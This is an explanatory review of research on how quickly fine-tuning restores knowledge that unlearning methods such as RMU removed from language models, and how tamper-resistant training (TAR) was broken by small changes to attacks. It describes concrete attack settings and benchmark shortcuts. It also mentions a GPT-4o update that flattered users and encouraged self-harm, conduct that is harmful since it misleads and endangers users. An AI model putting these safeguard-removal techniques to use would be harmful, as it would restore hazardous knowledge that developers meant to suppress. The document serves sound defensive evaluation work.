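# How quickly fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge or defeats tamper-resistant safeguards

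## How unlearning and its reversal are measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its knowledge is stored in billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text that now often contains trillions of tokens. In the process, the model picks up some knowledge that its developer would rather not make available to everyone, such as laboratory methods for altering dangerous viruses. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can bring that knowledge back, and researchers call its return *relearning*.

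The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore unlearned knowledge or defeat a safeguard matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. Nobody can recall those copies, and anyone who has one can switch off the filters around it and train it further. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make the process onerous. Published measurements of how onerous it is use different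 units, and most rely on one multiple-choice test with known flaws.

### Fine-tuning, forget sets and retain sets

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes a *loss* (a measure of how badly the model does on them), and shifts the weights a little to lower the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of the shift. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*.

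Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor), where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. A safeguard could withstand one kind of fine-tuning and fail against the other, so careful studies test both.

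Unlearning methods use a *forget set*, which contains the content the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which represents what it should keep. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the unlearned model as $f_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{U}(f_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{forget}}, D_{\text{retain}})$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning algorithm and $f_{\text{base}}$ is the base model. The tester then fine-tunes $f_{\text{unlearn}}$ on another dataset and checks whether a target part of the forget set comes back.

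What the test can show depends on the data used for this further fine-tuning. *Adversarial* fine-tuning uses text from the restricted subject, which would teach something even to a model never trained on that subject. If an unlearned model improves much faster than such a model, it probably still had the knowledge. *Benign* fine-tuning uses unrelated text, which teaches nothing about the target, so any recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* therefore takes as its ideal a model retrained without the forget set, which should still lack the knowledge after benign fine-tuning.

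### What RMU does to a model

Much of the work on relearning starts from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced together with the test discussed below. As late as November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counted it among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU leaves the model's answers out of its loss altogether. It works on *activations*, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and its loss has two terms. The first concerns the forget set:

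$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a passage of $L_x$ tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the vector of activations at one chosen layer when the model in training processes token $t$. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random, has length one and stays fixed throughout, and $c$ scales it up. The term is the average squared distance between the activations and $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so lowering it drags every token of restricted text towards the same meaningless point. Later layers then have little to work with. The second term holds everything else in place:

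$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}$ is the original model, which stays unchanged. The retain term grows when activations on harmless text drift from their original values. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 1200$ and $c = 6.5$ at layer 7.

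The first release of the paper described a predecessor called CUT, which steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Further experiments showed that a random vector worked just as well, because the benefit came from making the activations larger.

RMU is a light intervention that changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues searched over runs of 150 to 500 updates. On Zephyr-7B it cut accuracy on their biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the loss was concentrated in neighbouring subjects such as virology, where it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. The choice of retain set probably contributed to this. Li and colleagues had assembled general biology papers for the retain set but used Wikipedia text instead, because RMU performed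 better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set and so did not reteach its content.

Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe RMU models as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations for all later tokens are distorted. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed it for closed models, where a company can apply unlearning just before it serves the model, and they reported that fine-tuning undoes it.

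### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

The standard measure of success is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-choice questions. The 1,273 biology questions make up WMDP-Bio. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, because publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would help attackers. The model's answer is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after RMU.

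A test-taker can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got 405 of the same questions right. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a stated knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

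O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter subsets. The "robust" subset drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The "cloze" subset keeps 1,076 questions and drops 197 that make no sense without the list of choices, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers. For the cloze subset, the tester gives the model each question without the list, computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer. The next table gives scores for the 6.9-billion-parameter baseline that O'Brien and colleagues trained and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neither of which underwent unlearning or filtering of biology.

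| Question set | Questions | Baseline model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8% | 72.4% |
| Answerable from the choices alone | 405 | 73.3% | 89.1% |
| Robust | 868 | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.3% | 46.3% |

Partial recovery is harder to detect on the stricter subsets. On the cloze questions, the baseline scores only 11 points above chance, and with 1,076 questions the sampling error on a score is about 1.5 points.

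These shortcuts also cast doubt on the 25% score that *Forget What Comes Next*, following common practice, treats as the target for unlearning. A model that knew no biology but was good at exams would score well above that on the full set. When RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's score to 31%, it has probably disrupted the model's use of surface cues as well as its knowledge, as one would expect from a loss that scrambles the processing of biological text. Some of the rise after fine-tuning may therefore come from the model recovering its use of those cues.

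The cybersecurity part of WMDP provides a little direct evidence for this. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions one by one after an attack on an unlearned model. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other 7. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the direction expected if the model were using the shortcut.

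A second weakness is that the questions do not fully match the forget corpus. *SHRED* (2026) found that a substantial share of WMDP questions draw on knowledge from outside the corpus, even though the biology forget set consists of papers the question writers worked from. At least one long keyword from the correct answer appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of biology questions and 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, but many of these matches were coincidences of wording. Unlearning the corpus may therefore leave some answers untouched, and fine-tuning on it may fail to teach those answers.

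### Steps, examples and tokens

Studies state the size of a fine-tuning run in steps, examples or tokens. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, aimed at models whose developers had filtered the restricted subject out of the training data, shows how the three relate. It ran for 10,000 steps, with 16 sequences per step and up to 2,048 tokens per sequence:

$$10{,}000 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 = 327{,}680{,}000$$

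That makes at most 328 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report 305 million, which would fit if some sequences were shorter than the full length or if the 10,000 figure is rounded. The run went through the forget set twice, so only about half of those tokens were distinct text.

The number of tokens in a training step depends on the batch size. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the same models with batches of 4.2 million tokens, 128 times as large as those in the attack. The whole 10,000-step attack used as many tokens as 78 steps of pretraining, or roughly 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens they trained each model on.

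Differences in batch size can even reverse a ranking of tests by number of fine-tuning steps. In O'Brien and colleagues' table of the largest runs in earlier work, Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000 steps, while runs in the paper that introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, had up to 500. By steps, Łucki and colleagues' test looks six times as severe. But it used one example per step, for 3,000 in all, while batches in the TAR paper held up to 128, which allows for as many as 64,000 examples.

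Summaries of the field have also confused examples with steps. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, whereas independent testers find that the best methods hold for only several hundred *steps*. At 64 examples per step, 10,000 examples is about 156 steps, so the two figures need not conflict. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites the same observation but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look enormous. Independent tests may well be harsher than developers' own, but this comparison can't establish by how much.

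Even a count of training tokens leaves out the learning rate and the choice of data. Thousands of steps may barely change a model at a very low learning rate, while a few dozen can badly damage it at a very high one. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful outcome among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models failed against at least one attack. The experiments tested refusals of harmful requests rather than removal of knowledge, but for both kinds of safeguard, surviving a long run at one learning rate is weaker evidence of robustness than the step count suggests.

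The number of steps also doesn't track an attack's cost very well. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took longer, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, but that is still a modest amount of rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra expense, and that the main constraint may be good training text. They note that making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. If they are right, the number of distinct examples is a better measure of an attacker's burden than the number of steps.

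### The budget tested and the budget needed

A study may report the total length of a training run or the amount of training needed to bring the knowledge back, and readers easily mistake the first for the second. If a safeguard still holds when the run ends, the result shows only that this kind of attack needs more training than the run provided, by an unknown amount. If the knowledge has returned by the end, the run was long enough, but a small fraction of it may also have been enough, which researchers can tell only if they measured the model along the way. O'Brien and colleagues give this warning about their own table of earlier work, which lists the full length of each run even though some runs continued well past the point of success.

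Some tests deliberately fix the fine-tuning budget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes every unlearned model on 50 documents for five epochs, in batches of four, with a cap of 500 steps. If each document counts as one example, the run ends after about 65 steps, well below the cap. The paper claims only to rank unlearning methods at that budget and states that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

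The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover knowledge depends on what counts as recovery. Matching the original model's score may take many times as long as scoring clearly above chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a strict criterion, measuring how much fine-tuning a model trained on filtered data needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. It tested medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of at most 1.8 billion parameters.

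## How fast fine-tuning reverses RMU unlearning

RMU's developers reported that fine-tuning undoes the method, based on an experiment with its predecessor, CUT. They applied CUT to the open model Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered, but the experiment did not show how little training recovery takes. The model may also have learned some answers afresh from the forget set. Later studies used far less text, and text less similar to the forget set, yet a handful of examples still restored most of the multiple-choice score.

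### Recovery from five to fifteen examples

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took 15 WMDP questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer and fine-tuned the model on general background about the questions' subjects. They filtered out the answers so that the text could not itself teach them. They trained for one or two epochs in batches of four, which would be four steps per epoch, and at most eight in total, if each question supplied one example.

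Most of their experiments tested other unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set. They gave the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices, and GPT-4 rated the written answers from 1 to 10. A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27, and the short fine-tuning run raised its average to 6.2, about the same as before unlearning.

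With RMU, by contrast, fine-tuning restored most of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but little of the quality of written answers. Zephyr-7B's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% under RMU and rose to 48.1% after fine-tuning, which is more than four-fifths of the loss. The score for its written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 and recovered only to 2.24, and most of the answers were still one repeated token. A variant of the attack that exploited knowledge of which layers RMU had altered raised the written score to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy then reached only 40.3%. Hu and colleagues list their fine-tuning settings for five other methods but not for RMU, so the eight-step figure may not apply here. The gap between the two scores matters more, because the studies below rely on multiple-choice scores, and after RMU a model can pick the right letter again while still being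 unable to write a sentence about the subject.

Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the clearest measure of how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse RMU. They compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they trained themselves. One was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of forget-set answers. The other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse questions on the same subjects, which is ordinary safety training and isn't meant to remove knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU.

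| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples | MMLU before fine-tuning | MMLU after 5 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| DPO (refusals) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Training used one example per step for three epochs, so five examples took 15 steps and ten took 30. Each example held at most 1,024 tokens, so the five-example run used at most 5,120 tokens of distinct text. That run restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, in a tenth as many steps as the shortest RMU run that RMU's developers considered.

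RMU was the easiest of the three methods to reverse, easier even than refusal training. All three models recovered fully after fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, or 3,000 steps. Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's slower recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning, but they fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text and the other two on multiple-choice questions, which makes the recovery speeds harder to compare. NPO and DPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 and 8.4 points before any attack, compared with 1 point for RMU, and a model with more general damage may take longer to recover for that reason alone.

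The paper's abstract describes the ten examples as "unrelated", but they came from WMDP's retain set of general biology papers. These papers could hardly teach a model the answers to questions about dangerous viruses, though they are similar to the forgotten text in subject and style. The experiments also included Wikipedia articles, which are much less similar, but the 61.6% comes from the biology papers. It shows that a few examples of similar text are enough to restore lost accuracy, but not whether the same number of examples of any text would work. Three other methods, none involving fine-tuning, each restored at least two-thirds of the accuracy lost to RMU.

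### What a step count cannot show

We can't tell whether fifteen steps of fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or taught it again without knowing how many steps a model would need if it had truly lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this their main objection to relearning tests. A developer could also raise the step count by making fine-tuning slower, without removing any knowledge.

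They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been 1949, training would have left slightly different weights. If unlearning truly removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the unlearned weights which year was the right one. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is the trained model's weights, $U$ is the unlearning method and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

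Nobody can directly compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test they call retraining on T. They collect 785 facts chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The developer applies unlearning to all of them. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on 628 of the facts (T) and tests it on the other 157 (V). Because T contains no clues to V, the attacker can train for a long time without teaching the model the facts in V. If accuracy on V goes up, that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

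The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and several sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning worked on plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Each run went through T six times, or 3,768 training examples counting repeats. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of V. The test therefore asks whether the knowledge is still there at all, and says little about how fast it comes back. The measure is

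$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practice with the question format appears in both halves of the fraction.

Among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method tested. The methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with normal training on the retain set) and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on retained questions to 25%, retraining restored much of its accuracy on the forgotten dates.

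The exception was a dataset of invented names and birth years, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. The first version of the experiment had shown recovery on this dataset too, but after a reviewer's question they found that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. They suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is superficial and easy to undo. If so, benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts and then unlearn them will make some methods look more robust than they are.

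The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, which affects how to interpret both results. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best score on V was 31.2%. The original model cannot score above 100%, so complete removal would still produce a recovery rate of at least 31%. A rate under 35% therefore probably means that almost none of the knowledge remained.

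Correcting for guessing lowers the 88% recovery rate. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 56.3%. Once the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, the model has recovered 80% of its knowledge. Even 80% may be too high for WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach the model that shortcut. With 46% as the floor, recovery falls to 57%. Deeb and Roger ran the never-taught control only on birthdays, so the right floor for WMDP is unknown. Their evidence is stronger for historical dates, where all four choices are years and can't be told apart by length.

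A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was removed either. The test works when one change hides many facts, so that retraining on some of them restores the others. If each fact were hidden in a different place, retraining on T might leave V hidden. To probe this, Deeb and Roger built a model containing facts they knew were hidden. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, while training it to retain others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This result supports the test, but only in one artificial case. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used on a skill such as programming.

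### Is the knowledge hidden or removed?

These results fit the idea that RMU suppresses knowledge but leaves it in the weights, and that fine-tuning makes it accessible again. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested this idea in other ways.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that relearning tests usually lack: a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. It uses image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain this way. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the forget set right. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100%, while the same fine-tuning left the retrained model at 50%. This pattern held across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

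They also found that unlearning tends to be easier to reverse when it leaves the weights close to their original values. That would be consistent with RMU being easy to reverse, since it changes only three layers. However, recognising particular images is a very different task from answering questions about biology, so the finding may not carry over.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) derived a prediction from the masking idea. They suppose that ordinary unlearning creates a single "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so fine-tuning on any part of the set disables it for the whole set. Their method tries to create several inhibitors. It splits the forget set into parts A, B and C, and first unlearns A while keeping B and C. It then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If this account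 of inhibitors is right, fine-tuning on C should disable only the last one and leave A suppressed. Fine-tuning on A should disable all of them, because every stage suppressed A.

Results for Zephyr-7B were roughly consistent with this. The table gives the model's accuracy on one part of WMDP after fine-tuning on another part, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
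|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Layering protected A almost completely against an attacker who had only questions from C. Fine-tuning on raw text got around much of that protection, and an attacker who had material from A recovered C more easily than under plain RMU. This is good evidence that the knowledge was masked rather than removed, since training on A should not restore knowledge of C that was truly gone. Layering is a weak defence because its protection depends on which part of the forget set an attacker has. Qian and colleagues used one fixed set of fine-tuning settings, so a more thorough attack might recover more. They did not test fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text.

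A more mathematical version of the idea comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning reverses:

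$$\text{share reversed}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same degree of reversal. This would explain why so few steps reverse RMU, and it suggests that developers should make unlearning changes in low-variance directions.

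Xiao and colleagues found that redirecting RMU to the low-variance directions hardly helped it resist retraining. They ran the retraining-on-T test on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on their biology questions and 57.6% on cybersecurity. After ordinary RMU, retraining raised biology from 26.7% to 49.8% and cybersecurity from 28.7% to 54.6%. With redirected RMU, the scores after retraining were 48.7% and 53.9%. The gains were larger only when redirection was combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes the high-variance directions from each weight update. The combination held the cybersecurity score to 43.3% after retraining.

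Their best result on cybersecurity came from replacing RMU's loss with one that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. When this was combined with both techniques, the attack raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. Deeb and Roger's model that was never taught the birthdays scored about 31.6% on them too. The questions differ and this is one kind of attack, but the result suggests that the speed of recovery from RMU is partly due to RMU itself, and that other ways of unlearning a finished model can last longer.

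Researchers also disagree about which fine-tuning data restores the hidden knowledge. They usually assume that the text must share a topic with the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that similar syntax matters more, so sentences structured like the forgotten ones can restore knowledge even when they are about something else.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues give mixed evidence on how much the language of the fine-tuning text matters. After gradient ascent had cut a model's WMDP score to 24.7%, fine-tuning on background text about relevant subjects raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, while gibberish left it at 25.1%. German differs from English in vocabulary and word order, so the gain seems to have come mostly from the topic. In a toy experiment, they trained a model on lists of first names, made it forget that "Mark" follows "Anthony", and then fine-tuned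 it on various texts. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in 9% of cases, no better than gibberish, and lists of English women's names, which matched the original lists in form but not in content, restored it in 20%.

The RMU results can't show whether similar syntax alone is enough to restore unlearned knowledge, because the biology papers that restored Zephyr's score in 30 steps resemble the forget set in both topic and style. If it is, a company that lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model on its servers could not keep the knowledge hidden by screening their data for dangerous biology.

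## How long TAR's tamper-resistant training holds

RMU's loss doesn't reward unlearning that lasts through later fine-tuning, which may be why a few steps undo it. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) adds that objective to the loss. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones would fail to restore restricted knowledge. They assumed an attacker who can change any weight but is limited to a certain number of steps, for example 500, and won't use anything close to the compute needed to pretrain a model.

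In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. After independent testers broke the safeguard with 1,000 steps, Tamirisa and colleagues corrected two errors and now base their claim on 500. Even at 500 steps, it is hard to tell how much of the protection is just damage to the model.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR starts with a safeguard called Random Mapping. It is similar to RMU, but it acts on every layer and gives each token its own fixed random vector. On its own, Random Mapping is about as fragile as RMU. It lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised the accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

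The second phase repeats this loop 750 times:

1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, with 64 examples per step, as an attacker would. In the biology version, some attacks use one of two biology forget sets, while others start on harmless text and switch to a forget set partway through.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, it runs the copy on forget-set text that the simulated attacker has not seen and computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack is failing.
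3. It runs the original model on harmless text and computes a retain loss.
4. It updates the original model to lower both losses and throws the copy away.

In symbols, the model's weights $\theta$ should minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The retain loss combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty on activations that drift from their values at the start of this phase.

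TAR approximates each update by treating the simulated attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because tracing how each weight affects the outcome of 64 further training steps is impractical with billions of weights. It computes the change that would most hinder the attacked copy and applies it to the original. The approximation comes from meta-learning, which usually looks for weights that fine-tuning can improve quickly, whereas TAR looks for weights that it can't. The method takes a lot of compute, since 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

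An obvious choice for the tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, and earlier work had used it. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered and the loss stayed low. They had more success with *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens:

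$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives $\log(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$. With entropy as the target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the 64-step run. The difference is plausibly because a model can have a huge loss by being confidently wrong, which a few steps of training easily correct, whereas a model with no preference between tokens leaves less to correct.

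Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted an earlier method that reverses the attacker's loss. After attack, the model trained with it scored 50.6% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and its general accuracy was lower than TAR's.

### Results at 500 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version against 26 attacks, each 500 steps long. Most used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 per attack, more than four passes through the main biology forget set. The table gives averages over the 26 attacks. General accuracy is the score on MMLU without the subjects related to the restricted one. LLMU is an older unlearning method that raises the model's loss on the forget set.

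| Safeguard | General accuracy before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

In a separate 1,000-step run, the attacker's loss with LLMU fell in under 20 steps to the level at which WMDP-Bio accuracy returns. With TAR it never fell below 7, a loss at which the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

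Accuracy varies a good deal across the attacks behind the 35.2% average. The average would be the same if 21 attacks had left accuracy at 28.1% and five had raised it to 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training. Only two of the 26 attacks use low-rank fine-tuning, while 20 use the same forget set. The worst result matters more than the mean because an attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works.

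TAR also depends on its developers anticipating the attack. An earlier version was not trained against attacks that mix harmless and forget-set text, and two such attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% on average. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to the training lowered that average to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, which is fair, but an open-weight developer can only patch the weaknesses found before release.

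Developers can strengthen TAR's protection by simulating longer attacks during training or by putting more weight on the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase made the safeguard last longer in a 1,000-step attack. Protection therefore extends well beyond the length of the simulated attacks, though longer simulations require more computation. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, from 1 to 4 cut accuracy after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also cut general accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

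### From 5,000 steps to 500

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google challenged the original claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first repeated three of the original attacks on the released TAR model. They used the original code and settings, ran each attack for 1,000 steps, and changed only the order of the training data. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. Across five random orders, each attack exceeded 60% at least once. The published results fell within the range they observed, so the original runs were genuine but had used data orders that happened to favor TAR.

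Other small changes made the attacks recover accuracy more consistently. Replacing the original code with a widely used training program helped, as did a gentler learning-rate schedule, which recovered most of the lost accuracy every time with no noticeable extra computing. Low-rank fine-tuning also largely broke the safeguard, as the TAR paper itself had reported with little emphasis.

In the original attacks, Qi and colleagues saw enormous gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the loss. They suspect that the resulting weight changes were so large that they broke the model before it could relearn anything. The gentler schedule made smaller initial changes, which avoided most of the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly. If this explanation is right, TAR can cause the first steps of fine-tuning to break the model, but it offers much less protection if the model gets through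 them intact.

Qi and colleagues also found signs that the knowledge was still in the weights. As with RMU, fine-tuning on the retain set restored much of the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. The first released TAR model scored above 45% without this fine-tuning when they put the questions in Llama 3's standard chat format and let it write out its answers, compared with about 25% in the original format.

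In their updated paper, Tamirisa and colleagues trace two of these problems to errors. The first was that the instruction data in their retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so training preserved some of what it was meant to suppress. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, the weakness to chat format disappeared, as Qi and colleagues confirmed. The second error was in a software library that replaced the researchers' random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training.

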